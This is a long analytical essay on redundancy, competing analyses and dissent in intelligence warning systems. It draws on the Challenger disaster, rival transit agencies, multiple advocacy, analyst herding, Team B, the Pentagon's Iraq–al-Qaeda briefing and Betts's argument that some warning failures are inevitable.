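The choice of rule depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the table, going from "two of three" to "any one suffices" prevents 9.6 misses and adds about 1,340 false alarms, or roughly 140 for each miss prevented. The change is worth making if a miss does more than 140 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is plausible for a surprise nuclear attack and much less so for a border skirmish. Unanimity beats "two of three" only if a miss does less harm than about two false alarms, which is never true of a serious danger.

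A government can also use different rules for different responses. One body's alarm might be enough to move a satellite or call an urgent meeting, while mobilizing the reserves might require alarms from two. With the numbers above, the smaller response would occur in about 15 percent of periods and cover more than 99 percent of dangers, while the larger one would occur in fewer than 2 percent of periods. This seems clearly better than a single rule for everything, as long as the smaller response leads somebody to examine the evidence more closely.

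Majority rules have a serious weakness with unfamiliar dangers. A majority of three misses less often than a single body only when *p* is below one half, because only then is 3*p*² − 2*p*³ smaller than *p*. If each body would miss a danger 60 percent of the time, a majority of three misses it 65 percent of the time, while "any one suffices" misses it 22 percent of the time. Most bodies can be expected to overlook an unprecedented catastrophe, and a rule that requires two to agree will usually block the warning from the one that noticed. For such dangers, the case for redundancy is a case for letting a lone dissenter trigger some response, and its supporters have to accept the false alarms.

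### Heimann on the Challenger disaster

Landau wrote mostly about systems that either work or break down. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended Landau's theory to organizations that can make two kinds of error. NASA, for example, could launch an unsafe space shuttle or hold back a safe one.

Heimann compared series structures, in which every unit must approve before the agency acts, with parallel structures, in which approval from any one unit is enough. Suppose three reviewers each approve an unsafe launch 20 percent of the time and object to a safe one 5 percent of the time.

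| Structure | Unsafe launches that go ahead | Safe launches held back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer | 20% | 5% |
| Three in series | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Three in parallel | 48.8% | 0.01% |

Adding a reviewer in series makes unsafe launches rarer and needless delays more common, and adding one in parallel does the reverse. An agency that asks for "more redundancy" therefore has to specify which error it wants to prevent. The figures here are the same as the earlier ones for warnings, because an objection to a launch is a warning. Reviewers in series for approving a launch are in parallel for stopping it, since any one of them can stop it.

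*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had argued against launching because they feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints would not work in such cold weather. Thiokol's managers overruled them and recommended a launch. Landau and Chisholm recount that the NASA official who made the final decision never heard about the engineers' warning.

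On paper this was a series structure, since the contractor, NASA's field centers and its headquarters all had to certify that the shuttle was ready. Heimann argues that NASA had weakened these checks over the years. Political and budget pressure pushed it to avoid delays, and the changes it made in response left it more exposed to the opposite error, launching when it was unsafe. Landau and Chisholm describe a similar decline. During the Apollo program, a unit outside the chain of command reviewed every critical decision, including launches. The shuttle's managers reduced testing and parallel development to hold down costs, and called this "success-oriented management". One headline after the accident reported that NASA had cut 70 percent of the staff who checked quality.

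The engineers' objection also had to travel upward through several levels, any of which could stop it. If each of three levels passes on 80 percent of the warnings it receives, only about half reach the top. Only people who did not know enough about the O-rings had a formal veto, and adding a fourth or fifth official signature would not have fixed that. A direct line from the engineers to the official in charge would have helped more.

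Heimann's theory explains well why an agency would drift in this direction. Everyone notices a delay and somebody has to pay for it, while an unsafe launch usually turns out fine. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. After the accident, NASA moved the other way and repeatedly postponed the next flight, which did not take place until September 1988.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan later explained the disaster differently, arguing that engineers and managers had come to accept O-ring damage as normal over successive flights. If the reviewers all shared that view, their number and the way NASA connected them would have mattered less than Heimann thought.

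### Rival transit agencies

Jonathan Bendor, a student of Landau's, applied the argument to public transit in *Parallel Systems* (1985). In Minneapolis–St. Paul, for example, two public bodies planned for the same region. In the early 1970s the Metropolitan Transit Commission wanted a rail system costing more than a billion dollars, while the Metropolitan Council preferred express buses. Each had the expertise to find faults in the other's plan and a strong motive to look for them. State legislators could therefore hear the case against rail from people who knew the subject, which would not have happened if one agency had planned everything.

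The rivalry was less useful for getting anything built. The rail system never went ahead, and the region's first modern light-rail line opened only in 2004. In Heimann's terms, the two agencies were in parallel for proposing ideas and in series for carrying them out, because either could obstruct the other. Whether that was a failure depends on whether the rail plan was good. The lesson is clearer for a warning system, which can benefit greatly from having two bodies judge a danger separately but will respond more slowly if both must consent before anyone acts.

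The San Francisco Bay Area offers a simpler example of successful redundancy among operators. In January 1979 a fire closed the rail tunnel under the bay for more than two months. Buses run by a separate agency, on routes that partly duplicated the trains, kept carrying commuters over the bridge. When the trains were running normally, an efficiency expert might well have recommended cutting those routes because of the overlap.

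Bendor also argued, as Doran reports, that redundant bodies can improve reliability without the complete independence Landau had asked for. Suppose again that one body misses 20 percent of dangers. Adding a second, fully independent body would reduce the misses to 4 percent. If the second body instead misses half of the dangers the first misses, the two together still miss only 10 percent. The benefit disappears only if the second body always fails when the first does, or if, as the political scientist Michael Ting has suggested, each body puts in less effort because the other exists.

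### When a second body is worth the money

*Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy* (Blanken and Lepore, 2012) argues that the word "redundancy" covers four different arrangements, which depend on whether the units are alike and whether one success is enough. The paper quotes and rejects both Donald Rumsfeld's claim, as US defense secretary, that "a person performing a redundant task is not contributing to our defense" and the military historian Frederick Kagan's view that redundancy is "inherently a virtue in war."

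| | Identical units | Different units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One success is enough | True redundancy: spare paths in a communications network | Mission overlap: nuclear bombers, submarines and land-based missiles |
| Every unit's output is useful | Expanded capacity: more armored divisions | Portfolio diversification: fighter planes and antiaircraft guns |

Warning of an attack belongs in the top row, since one timely warning can be enough. (Despite its name, mission overlap is a kind of duplication. Each part of the nuclear force was meant to be able to do the whole job.)

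For the top row, Blanken and Lepore give a simple test. Let *s* be the chance that a unit succeeds, *V* the value of success and *C* the cost of a unit. One unit is worth *sV* − *C*. With two independent units, at least one succeeds with probability *s*(2 − *s*), so the pair is worth *s*(2 − *s*)*V* − 2*C*. Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that the extra unit pays for itself if

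*s*(1 − *s*)*V* > *C*.

The factor 1 − *s* appears because the second unit matters only when the first fails. A backup adds little if the first unit is nearly perfect or if the backup itself rarely works.

A body that catches 80 percent of dangers has *s* = 0.8, so a second one like it adds 0.16*V*. The table below assumes that each body costs $50 million a year and that the danger has a 1 percent chance of arising in any year. The third column shows how much harm a successful warning must prevent before each new body is worth its budget. Blanken and Lepore's test leaves out false alarms, so the last column includes their cost, at $1 billion each, under the "any one suffices" rule.

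| Body added | Share of dangers that only it would catch | Break-even harm, ignoring false alarms | Break-even harm, counting false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second | 16% | $31 billion | $61 billion |
| Third | 3.2% | $156 billion | $296 billion |
| Fourth | 0.64% | $781 billion | $1.4 trillion |

The Covid-19 pandemic cost the world trillions of dollars, so a second and third body watching for pandemics look easy to justify if governments would heed them. For a danger that might do $10 billion of damage, even a second body is a waste. Critics who call redundancy wasteful are therefore sometimes right, but that depends far more on the size of the danger than on the office budgets they tend to add up. False alarms roughly double the cost of redundancy in this example, which is one more reason to take only cheap measures when a single body raises an alarm.

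A second body is worth more if it fails at different times from the first. Blanken and Lepore consider the extreme case in which the two never fail together. The condition then becomes (1 − *s*)*V* > *C*, and in the example above the second body adds 0.2*V* instead of 0.16*V*. They quote Kagan on the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when bad weather kept American attack planes from flying against enemy armor but tanks could still fight. Similarly, clouds can hide troops from a satellite without affecting an office that intercepts their radio messages. So a government with money for one more body should generally choose one with different sources and methods, even if a copy of the first would be cheaper to set up.

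Blanken and Lepore also explain how redundancy can be wasteful. Agencies like to grow, and contractors and members of Congress like the spending. In the 1950s the US Air Force and Army each developed a medium-range missile, and one general said the two were "about as alike as the Ford and the Chevrolet." But a unit that was a mistake to create may still be worth keeping. Blanken and Lepore think the Marine Corps's special operations command, announced in 2005, was hard to justify because the other services already had such forces. Since it existed, they suggested letting it compete with the older units and try new methods. The same could apply to a second warning office that was created only because a committee chairman wanted it.

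Sometimes an agency duplicates another's work because it can't count on the other's help. The Marines keep their own attack aircraft, partly because they believe that the Navy and the Air Force let them down in the Second World War and Korea. An army command that depends on a national agency for warning has a similar worry, because that agency may be busy with somebody else's crisis. The command may be better off paying for its own small team of analysts than relying on a promise of help that the agency might break. If the government can enforce that promise, though, the extra team is unnecessary.

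A rival can also show what is possible. Outsiders often can't judge how well an agency is doing, particularly when it says a task is too hard. The economist William Niskanen argued, in Doran's summary, that a monopoly agency can get too large a budget because only it knows what its work really costs, and that competition would bring the budget down. Blanken and Lepore give the example of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which the US government founded to compete with Los Alamos on nuclear weapons. When the Navy wanted a small one-megaton warhead for its Polaris missile, Los Alamos scientists said it could not be done, according to the physicist Edward Teller. Teller promised that Livermore would deliver one in five years, and a submarine successfully tested the missile in May 1962.

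## The case for competing judgments: making dissent visible

Even before Livermore had built anything, Teller's promise helped the Navy by showing the admirals that competent physicists disagreed about whether a small warhead was possible. If Los Alamos had been the only laboratory, the admirals might never have learned of this disagreement. A second organization can help a leader by revealing such disagreement, even if it is no more accurate than the first.

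Suppose a president relies on one agency, which is right 80 percent of the time about whether a danger is real. One in five of its judgments is wrong, but they all look equally solid. Now add a second, equally accurate agency that works independently. If the president still follows the first agency whenever the two disagree, the president will be right just as often as before. But the two agencies agree 68 percent of the time, and when they agree they are right 94 percent of the time. In the other 32 percent of cases, the president knows that following either agency is no better than tossing a coin.

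Knowing this is valuable if the president can take a cautious middle course, such as a partial alert. Suppose a wrong decision costs $10 billion and the middle course costs $3 billion whatever happens. With one agency, the president's best option is to follow it every time, which costs an average of $2 billion per case. With two, the president can follow them when they agree and take the middle course when they don't, which lowers the average to $1.36 billion.

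A coordinator who merges the two judgments into one agreed text removes this benefit. Supporters of competing judgments want the leader to see both judgments, and the reasons for them, before anyone applies a decision rule.

### Multiple advocacy

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the political scientist Alexander George proposed a way for leaders to use disagreement among their officials. Officials with different views argue in front of the leader, who decides only after hearing them all. Departments argue anyway, but the one with the most staff or the best access tends to win. George wanted the leader, with help from a neutral assistant, to manage the argument and keep it balanced. He called this a "mixed system" because it combines central management with open competition among advocates.

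He set several conditions. The leader has to make sure somebody argues for each serious option. If one advocate has fewer analysts or less information, the leader has to make up the difference. Someone also has to watch for malfunctions, such as advisers who settle their differences in private and then bring the leader a single recommendation. The leader has to take part personally, and there has to be enough time for a real exchange.

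A government can meet these conditions more easily for strategic warning than for tactical warning, which may leave only hours. George was also writing about policy choices, where several options may be reasonable, whereas a warning is a judgment of fact, and some readings of the evidence are poor. If the leader gives a weak case staff and speaking time to balance the debate, that case may look as strong as a good one.

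Rival agencies also need someone to settle their disputes. Government Executive's *When Interagency Conflict Is a Good Thing* describes a conflict from the early 1980s, when the workplace safety agency told American chocolate makers to put sound baffling around their machines. The food safety agency insisted on stainless steel machinery to keep the chocolate clean. The manufacturers could not satisfy both until a White House office intervened. The article draws on work by the legal scholars Daniel Farber and Anne Joseph O'Connell, who think such conflicts are most useful when the agencies bring different expertise and information to a decision.

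Thirty years later, *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002) reviewed the evidence and concluded that practices like these had helped governments uncover avoidable errors. It also found that leaders had adopted the practices unevenly, which made them hard to evaluate. George co-wrote the paper, so its assessment is not independent.

### Why analysts follow one another

Multiple advocacy assumes that experts will say what they think. *Intelligence Failures* (Garicano and Posner, 2005) uses organizational economics to explain why they might not. It attributes the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction partly to herding, in which analysts join the prevailing view even when their own evidence points the other way. The paper draws on earlier research about careers, including a 1990 model by the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein.

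Suppose half of all analysts are good and half are poor, and nobody, including the analysts, knows which are which. Good analysts are right 80 percent of the time, but they all read the evidence the same way, so an enemy who fools one fools them all. Poor analysts are right half the time. An attack is as likely as not, and the first analyst reports that one is coming. The second analyst has seen this report but reads the evidence as showing that no attack is coming. Later everyone learns what happened, and the boss works out how likely the second analyst is to be good.

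| What the second analyst reported | If the report was right | If the report was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same as the first | 65% | 46% |
| The opposite | 53% | 13% |

Being wrong alone badly damages an analyst's reputation, but being wrong with others does little harm because good analysts are sometimes wrong together. The two analysts' readings conflict and are equally reliable, so the second analyst thinks an attack is as likely as not. Agreeing with the first analyst therefore gives the second an average reputation of about 56 percent, and disagreeing gives 33 percent, so an analyst who wants a promotion will agree.

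A boss who sees through this will give no credit for agreement, but that only puts the analyst back at the starting figure of 50 percent, which is still better than 33. The third and fourth analysts face the same choice. Ten analysts may send the president ten matching reports that together contain no more evidence than the first.

Separate organizations weaken herding because analysts who haven't seen the other agency's report have nothing to copy. They may also have a boss who judges them only on their own record. In the example, that boss would put the chance that an analyst is good at 62 percent after a right answer and 29 percent after a wrong one, regardless of what anyone else had said. Reporting the more likely answer is then safest for the analyst's career.

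But separating agencies can also hinder information sharing. Garicano and Posner argue that centralizing intelligence improves sharing but increases herding, so a government can reduce one problem only by accepting more of the other. Analysts in competing agencies may oversell their information, withhold it or delay reporting it. Sales (2009), in *Share and Share Alike*, explains that whole agencies also withhold information because they see sharing as a threat to their autonomy and their influence with senior officials.

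Garicano and Rayo (2015), in *Why organizations fail*, describe a similar problem inside the FBI. A field agent can pursue leads that will solve his own cases or work with others to find patterns that might reveal a terrorist plot. The bureau can easily measure and reward solved cases, so agents tend to concentrate on them. This made the FBI successful at fighting crime, but Garicano and Rayo think it was also crucial to the failure before September 11. Decentralized authority lets people act on what they know locally, but they have little reason to work together.

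By 2010, Garicano and Posner were stressing this cost. According to *Espiões dos EUA podem aprender com a Toyota* (2010), a summary of their article in the *Wall Street Journal*, they complained that America's 16 intelligence agencies had information on recent attacks but had not acted on it. They blamed poor communication, duplicated work and slow analysis.

A government can reduce the tradeoff by sharing evidence and conclusions at different times. An article in Reason suggests giving analysts one another's raw data but withholding their colleagues' conclusions until they have reached their own. An analyst in Phoenix could then see the visa records without learning what officials at headquarters think of them. This works less well when newspapers have already published the first conclusion.

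### Rivals, devil's advocates and footnotes

A rival organization is the most expensive way to produce disagreement. Because it has its own staff, bosses and career ladder, it can keep up an unpopular view for years, whether or not the view is correct. Competition improves private industry partly by driving bad firms out of business, but the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, point out that intelligence agencies rarely have to fear this. After a failure, governments usually create another agency and keep the old one.

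A devil's advocate takes far fewer resources. A leader can appoint one for an afternoon, or set up a permanent unit as Israel's military intelligence did after 1973. The role gives its holder some protection, since nobody can blame an official for making an argument that the job requires. But colleagues may discount the argument for the same reason.

A right to record dissent does not require a new office. When American agencies write a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint judgment on a major question, any of them can object in the text. In the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), Senator Gary Hart wrote that agencies used this right often. Senator Malcolm Wallop replied that for years their dissents had been "confined to little footnotes," and that dissenters had only recently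 won the right to set out their view in parallel text. The committee wanted estimates to give the assumptions, evidence and reasoning behind each view.

Even a good dissenting footnote is useful only if leaders read it. Two agencies put their doubts about Iraq's aluminum tubes into the 2002 estimate, but this had little effect on the decision to go to war. The right to dissent also belongs to agencies, so a lone analyst has to persuade a boss before the president can learn of the objection.

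### Assigned and sincere dissent

A government could avoid paying for rival agencies if assigned dissent worked as well as sincere dissent. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared the two in experiments around 2000. In the first, a devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more support for the view they already held, whereas a sincere dissenter led them to consider other possibilities. But the participants did not know what the devil's advocate really believed, which might explain the difference.

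The next experiment, which Nemeth describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. In one condition, the group did not know the advocate's view. In another, it knew that the advocate privately agreed with the majority. In the third, it knew that the advocate believed the position the experimenter had assigned. Most people would expect this last advocate to have the same effect as a sincere dissenter, because both believe what they argue.

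Nemeth and colleagues measured the number and quality of participants' solutions. Sincere dissent produced better results than all three kinds of devil's advocate, including the one who believed the argument. Assigning the role seems to have weakened the dissent, possibly because a person who voluntarily argues against a group risks its disapproval, and the others take this as a sign that the argument deserves thought.

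German psychologists found something similar with 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies, whom they divided into groups of three. In some groups, all the members preferred the same option, while in others they really disagreed. The psychologists also gave some groups a devil's advocate. People tend to look for information that supports what they already favor, and real disagreement did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate did.

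Other evidence is more favorable to using a devil's advocate. Roberto (2012) reports an experiment, conducted with Brian Waddell and Sukki Yoon, in which groups tried to solve a murder mystery and different members held different clues. In some groups, the experimenters told one member to question assumptions and encourage the others to think differently. These groups did much better than groups without a devil's advocate. The task is more like warning than Nemeth's was, because the group can identify the murderer only by combining its members' clues.

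The results are compatible, because Roberto and his colleagues compared having a devil's advocate with having none, while Nemeth compared a devil's advocate with a sincere dissenter. Assigned dissent seems to be better than no dissent but worse than sincere dissent. It is less clear how far this holds in an intelligence agency. Laboratory subjects don't risk a promotion by dissenting, so the experiments leave out the pressure that Garicano and Posner thought so important. That pressure would silence sincere dissenters first, so assigned dissent may be more useful in an agency than it appears in a laboratory.

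Giving people different jobs can lead them to disagree sincerely about the evidence, which a government can't order them to do. In 2001 and 2002, two CIA offices worked on a paper about Iraq's links to al-Qaeda. According to *Iraqi Support for Terrorism*, the counterterrorism office looked aggressively for connections because its job was to support operations against terrorists. The regional office for the Middle East accepted only well-supported reports that several sources confirmed. The two offices disagreed within the same agency, and neither was arguing a position it had been assigned.

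### When the leader already has an answer in mind

All of these devices serve the same customer, which may make them ineffective. The economist Michael McKee makes this argument against Garicano and Posner in *The Organizational Design of Intelligence Failures* (2008). Sellers who compete for many buyers have reason to offer different products, but intelligence agencies compete for the favor of one administration, which controls their budgets and promotions. If the administration has made up its mind, McKee argues, the agencies will compete to supply more evidence for what it already believes.

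As evidence, McKee points out that American agencies gave the public a consistent story about Iraq's weapons, when real rivals would have offered conflicting ones. But agencies that had all made the same honest mistake would also have told a consistent story, and some agencies did dissent. McKee thinks a leader could create real competition by giving a larger budget to whichever agency later proved right, but the truth may take years to come out, and by then there may be a different president.

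A leader can also look for a body that will give the answer they want. In the earlier example, a leader who consulted ten honest, independent bodies had a 40 percent chance of hearing a false alarm in a quiet period. A leader who can pick the members of a new body can get the answer they want from that body alone.

### Team B

The push for the most famous American experiment in competitive analysis began in 1975. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders that included Edward Teller, thought the National Intelligence Estimates were understating the progress of Soviet weapons, and its chairman asked President Ford to order a competing analysis. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, put this off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to it in 1976. POGO's *It's Time to Bench Team B* attributes Bush's agreement to pressure from Ford, who faced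 a strong challenge from the Republican right in that year's primaries.

There were three B Teams, all with access to the agencies' data. Two examined technical questions, and the third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet aims. The B Teams had little contact with the agencies' analysts, the A Team, while writing their drafts. The two sides then met three times to argue.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the technical teams contributed constructively, with give-and-take. The Pipes team did less well. Its members all came from "one segment of the spectrum of opinion," which the committee thought settled the outcome in advance. They also spent much of their effort attacking old estimates, although the board and Bush had agreed that the team would write alternatives to parts of the new one. The agencies made things worse by sending fairly junior specialists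 to debate prestigious outsiders. Someone then leaked a garbled account to the press.

George's conditions explain much of this. Nobody made sure that the advocates covered the range of views or that the two sides were evenly matched.

Hart was harsher than the committee, calling the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. He wrote that the agencies already disagreed among themselves and that the Defense Department had more people on the A Team than the CIA or the State Department. He thought the B Team intimidated more balanced analysts instead of encouraging dissent. Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel* quotes Paul Warnke, a former arms control official, as saying that the panel's members had "made careers of viewing the Soviet menace with alarm."

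Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan was not surprised by the one-sided membership. The board had wanted to know whether the evidence could support a different conclusion, so it made sense to choose people who had reached one. He suggested that a similar exercise in 1962 would have used people who doubted that the Soviets were ahead in missiles. People who dislike a panel's findings will always call it biased, and Moynihan thought the proper test was how well each side explained and predicted events. Wallop agreed that nobody could judge the quality of the two analyses without asking which was correct, something the committee had declined to do. He wrote that the estimates had understated the Soviet buildup for ten years.

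By Moynihan's test, the agencies did badly before 1976, and so did Team B afterward. In the 1960s the agencies underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would have. But Team B expected 500 of the new Soviet Backfire bombers by early 1984, and the actual number was less than half that. The team also found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, but suggested that one might be in service anyway. The team still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints parts of its report and argues that some of the faults it found persist in American assessments of other countries.

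The committee recommended keeping outside reviews but choosing broadly representative experts. Moynihan could answer that a representative panel may reproduce the consensus. A government could avoid this by commissioning a team on each side. In 1976 nobody asked another team whether the evidence could support a less alarming view of the Soviet Union, which suggests that the board was more interested in changing the estimate than in learning how uncertain it was.

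### The Pentagon's briefing on Iraq and al-Qaeda

In July 2002, Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz told three staff members to critically review the agencies' reports of contacts between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Two of them worked in the policy office under Douglas Feith. According to the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy's *OUSD(P) Comments on Draft of a Proposed Report* (2007), they were to examine the reports without assuming that Iraq's secular rulers would never cooperate with Islamic extremists. On its face, that was a sensible assumption to question.

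One of the three wrote a memo called "Iraq and al-Qaida: Making the Case", and together they prepared a briefing. They gave it to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, then to George Tenet at the CIA, and in September to senior aides of the president and vice president. They described the relationship between Iraq and al-Qaeda as "mature" and "symbiotic". According to Senator Carl Levin's office (2007), the CIA and the Pentagon's own intelligence agency disavowed that description, and the intelligence agencies never found an operational relationship.

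Analysts had little chance to answer the briefing in front of the people who heard it. According to an account carried by Scoop, a senior analyst rebutted the examples point by point, but the rebuttal did not go to the White House with the briefing. The version given to the president's aides there also had a slide criticizing the agencies' methods. The staff left that slide out when they briefed Tenet, the head of the agencies, so he did not know he had to answer the criticism.

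The Pentagon's inspector general concluded in 2007 that the office had broken no law and was authorized to do its work, but that the work was "inappropriate". At a U.S. Senate hearing, Senator Carl Levin quoted the finding that the office had produced and circulated "alternative intelligence assessments", some of which contradicted the agencies' consensus. Levin (2007), in *Statement of Senator Carl Levin at the Senate Armed Services Committee Briefing*, charged that the assessments were meant to help make the case for war.

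Feith called the inspector general's conclusion "bizarre", according to The New York Sun's *Pre-War Intel Inappropriate but not Illegal*. The Washington Times (2007) reported that his successor, Eric Edelman, wrote the department's rebuttal. Rumsfeld and Wolfowitz had ordered the work, and Edelman saw nothing improper in officials asking their own staff to criticize the intelligence they received. Those officials already had the agencies' reports and could see that the briefing differed. Tenet himself had told Congress of contacts going back a decade. Edelman also warned that the finding would discourage the hard questions that every inquiry since September 11 had called for.

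The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy had evidence of politics on the agencies' side too. Early in 2002, one of the three staff members had found an old CIA report that Osama bin Laden had received training from an Iraqi service. She asked for the underlying reports to go to analysts throughout the government. By her account, a senior military analyst told her this would be "playing into the hands of people like Wolfowitz." He also had ordinary reasons, such as the age of the information, but holding back evidence because of who might use it is still a political decision.

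This is a good defense of asking the question, but it does little to justify how the staff delivered the answer. The staff's careers depended on the officials who wanted that answer, so the office lacked the separate incentives that make a rival useful. A hearing with Tenet's analysts in the room would not have hurt Wolfowitz if the case was sound.

In a draft of the report, the inspector general recommended that whenever the policy office disagreed with the agencies, it should state their consensus and explain why it differed. The office objected that it would have to check every policy paper with the agencies first. That would burden routine work, but the government could limit the rule to papers written to inform the White House about a threat. The narrower rule would still have required the staff to put the agencies' view beside their own in the September briefing.

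## The case that some warning failures are inevitable

A briefing rule can ensure that a leader hears two views, but not that the leader weighs them fairly. Richard Betts thought this limit mattered more than how a government arranges its agencies. He gave his reasons in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), which he wrote after the Vietnam War and after serving on the staff of the Church Committee, a Senate investigation of the intelligence agencies.

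### Four premises

The evidence before an attack usually fits several explanations. An army massing on a border is hard to hide, but it may not be there to attack. *Strategic Surprise—Always?* (2024), an INSS essay by the Israeli scholar Azar Gat, lists four other possible purposes: to extract a concession, to impress the public at home, to guard against an attack the army's own government fears, or to hold an exercise. Often one of these is the real purpose. In July 1990, American satellite images showed Iraq's forces gathering near Kuwait. The United States, Kuwait and Israel's military intelligence had separate agencies assessing the buildup, but all three took it for a bluff over a disputed oil field. Iraq invaded on August 2.

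Analysts hedge when faced with evidence like this. Betts called this ambivalence of judgment, and Trujillo explains that a hedged assessment lets leaders use whichever part supports their policy. Betts's notes give an example from Vietnam. The CIA was criticizing the results of bombing by the summer of 1964, but it occasionally issued more hopeful papers, and in June 1965 McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, drew the president's attention to one of them. Removing the hedges can be just as harmful. A review in The American Interest of Betts's later book *Enemies of Intelligence* faults the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons because its managers kept the "weasel words" out, which made it sound far more certain than the thin evidence allowed.

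Reforms also wear off. They take time and money, and officials drop procedures that bring them no visible benefit. *Terrorism Risks and 'Timeless Problems'*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a cycle after September 11 that began with a huge consensus for taking every precaution. But following up every fragment of worrying data takes more and more people, much of their effort leads nowhere, and the public resents the waste until the next disaster.

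Betts gave most weight to his remaining premise, that leaders often hear correct warnings and dismiss them. *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (Wirtz, 2024) describes two such cases, in passages quoted on the blog Talentcel and Narcissism Research. One historian counted 84 warnings available to Stalin before Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. Stalin suspected a provocation, and officials who reported German preparations risked execution. In 1990 Charles Allen, the National Intelligence Officer for Warning, interpreted the Iraqi buildup correctly. He issued a "warning of war" memo and took satellite pictures to the National Security Council a week before Iraq invaded Kuwait. The administration did nothing to prevent the invasion, although Allen held the only American post devoted to warning.

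This premise limits what redundancy can achieve. In the earlier example, independent bodies each miss 20 percent of dangers, and any one of them can trigger a warning. If the leader acts on only three in four correct warnings, the government fails to act on 40 percent of dangers with one body, about 26 percent with three, and 25 percent with ten. If the leader instead acted on nine in ten warnings from a single body, the government would fail on 28 percent, nearly as good as adding two bodies. The extra bodies' false alarms might also make the leader less willing to listen.

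### Six remedies and their side effects

Betts examined six common remedies. He thought each one either was impractical, because leaders have so little time, or created new problems while solving old ones.

Worst-case analysis means acting on the most dangerous reading of the evidence. It is expensive and raises more false alarms. It can also provoke the other side, since a country that mobilizes out of fear may look like an attacker to its neighbor. Stalin forbade patrols across the German lines in 1941 partly because he feared provoking Germany.

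Betts also doubted that governments could meet George's conditions for multiple advocacy. A president can give each advocate a staff and a place in the debate, but can rarely make them equal in competence, influence or bargaining skill. Even if a president succeeded, equal advocacy would strengthen wrong arguments along with right ones when data are poor and time is short. A leader who isn't an expert would still have to choose between experts who disagree, and might pick the most convenient view.

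A devil's advocate can fail if colleagues take a poor argument seriously because it is somebody's job to make it, or if they dismiss a good one for the same reason. Colleagues who get used to routine objections may also stop noticing real ones. In Nemeth's later experiments, assigned dissent did less than sincere dissent, which fits the worry that good arguments will be dismissed better than the worry that poor ones will be taken seriously.

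Consolidation can remove duplicated work, but rivalry and bureaucracy tend to return, and cuts can leave gaps. When a government throws out chaff, Betts wrote, "some wheat is bound to go with it." In his 1978 notes, he also compared Israel with the United States. After the 1973 war, Israeli reformers proposed six changes, including an intelligence adviser to the prime minister, a stronger research department in the foreign ministry and a central evaluation unit. The United States had its own version of all six, yet its agencies had also failed to foresee the war. These arrangements were clearly not enough, though one shared failure can't show that they were worthless.

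Rewarding analysts for accurate forecasts or punishing them for errors penalizes some good work. In Dujmovic's account of the 2007 book, Betts points out that an analyst can be wrong for the right reasons. Judging by results also favors anyone who always predicts calm. Betts repeats a story about a British official who served in the Foreign Office's research department from 1903 to 1950 and denied every year that war was coming. "I was only wrong twice," the man said. His forecasts were right about 96 percent of the time but useless as warnings, because they missed both wars.

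Finally, a government could train leaders and analysts to notice their own biases. Most leaders have little time or desire for this, and "cognition cannot be altered by legislation," as Betts later put it. Training against one mistake can also encourage the opposite one. Betts blamed the surprise of October 1973 largely on people who disregarded raw warning signs because finished analyses contradicted them. In the Cyprus crisis the next year, American officials paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to the analyses.

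These are good reasons to expect side effects, but Betts rarely shows how large the effects are. A remedy is still worthwhile if the problem it creates is smaller than the one it solves. The "two of three" rule, for example, reduced both misses and false alarms in the earlier calculation, as long as the three bodies were independent.

Betts did favor small reforms, such as having a generalist known for "exceptional thinking" argue in every major estimate that events might break with the past. Experts are especially likely to miss a move that looks foolish. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, according to The American Interest, people at the CIA joked that the analysts had been right and the Soviets had got it wrong.

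### What "inevitable" means

"The best of intelligence systems will have big failures," Betts wrote in a passage quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *In Print* (2007). He thought some failures were avoidable, though. His 2007 book sorts the causes into three kinds of "enemies". The first are foreign adversaries, who hide their plans. The second are ordinary organizational faults, such as negligence or a shortage of people with the right skills, which managers can often correct. The third are the "inherent enemies", which include the limits of human perception and memory and tradeoffs such as speed against accuracy. Betts thought governments could sometimes overcome these too, but only with great difficulty.

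Reform can be worthwhile even if failure is almost certain in the long run, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose a country faces ten serious dangers over a generation, and its chance of catching each one is independent of the others.

| Chance of catching each danger | Expected misses | Chance of at least one miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 2 | 89% |
| 90% | 1 | 65% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 40% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 10% |

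If a country faces ten threats, raising the chance of a successful warning for each from 80 to 90 percent prevents one disaster on average, but the country will still probably suffer at least one. Voters who expect no disasters would call the reform a failure.

This is why Betts wanted people to judge agencies by their ratio of successes to failures rather than by the failures that make headlines. In the table, the 80 percent agency is only about twice as likely as the 95 percent agency to have at least one miss, so a single disaster is weak evidence that an agency is bad. A government that reorganizes after every disaster will sometimes take apart a good system.

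But a success rate can mislead too, as the Foreign Office official's record shows. Anyone judging an agency by its success rate also has to count the harm done by each miss and compare the agency with someone who always predicts peace. The public can't check many of the successes, because they stay secret.

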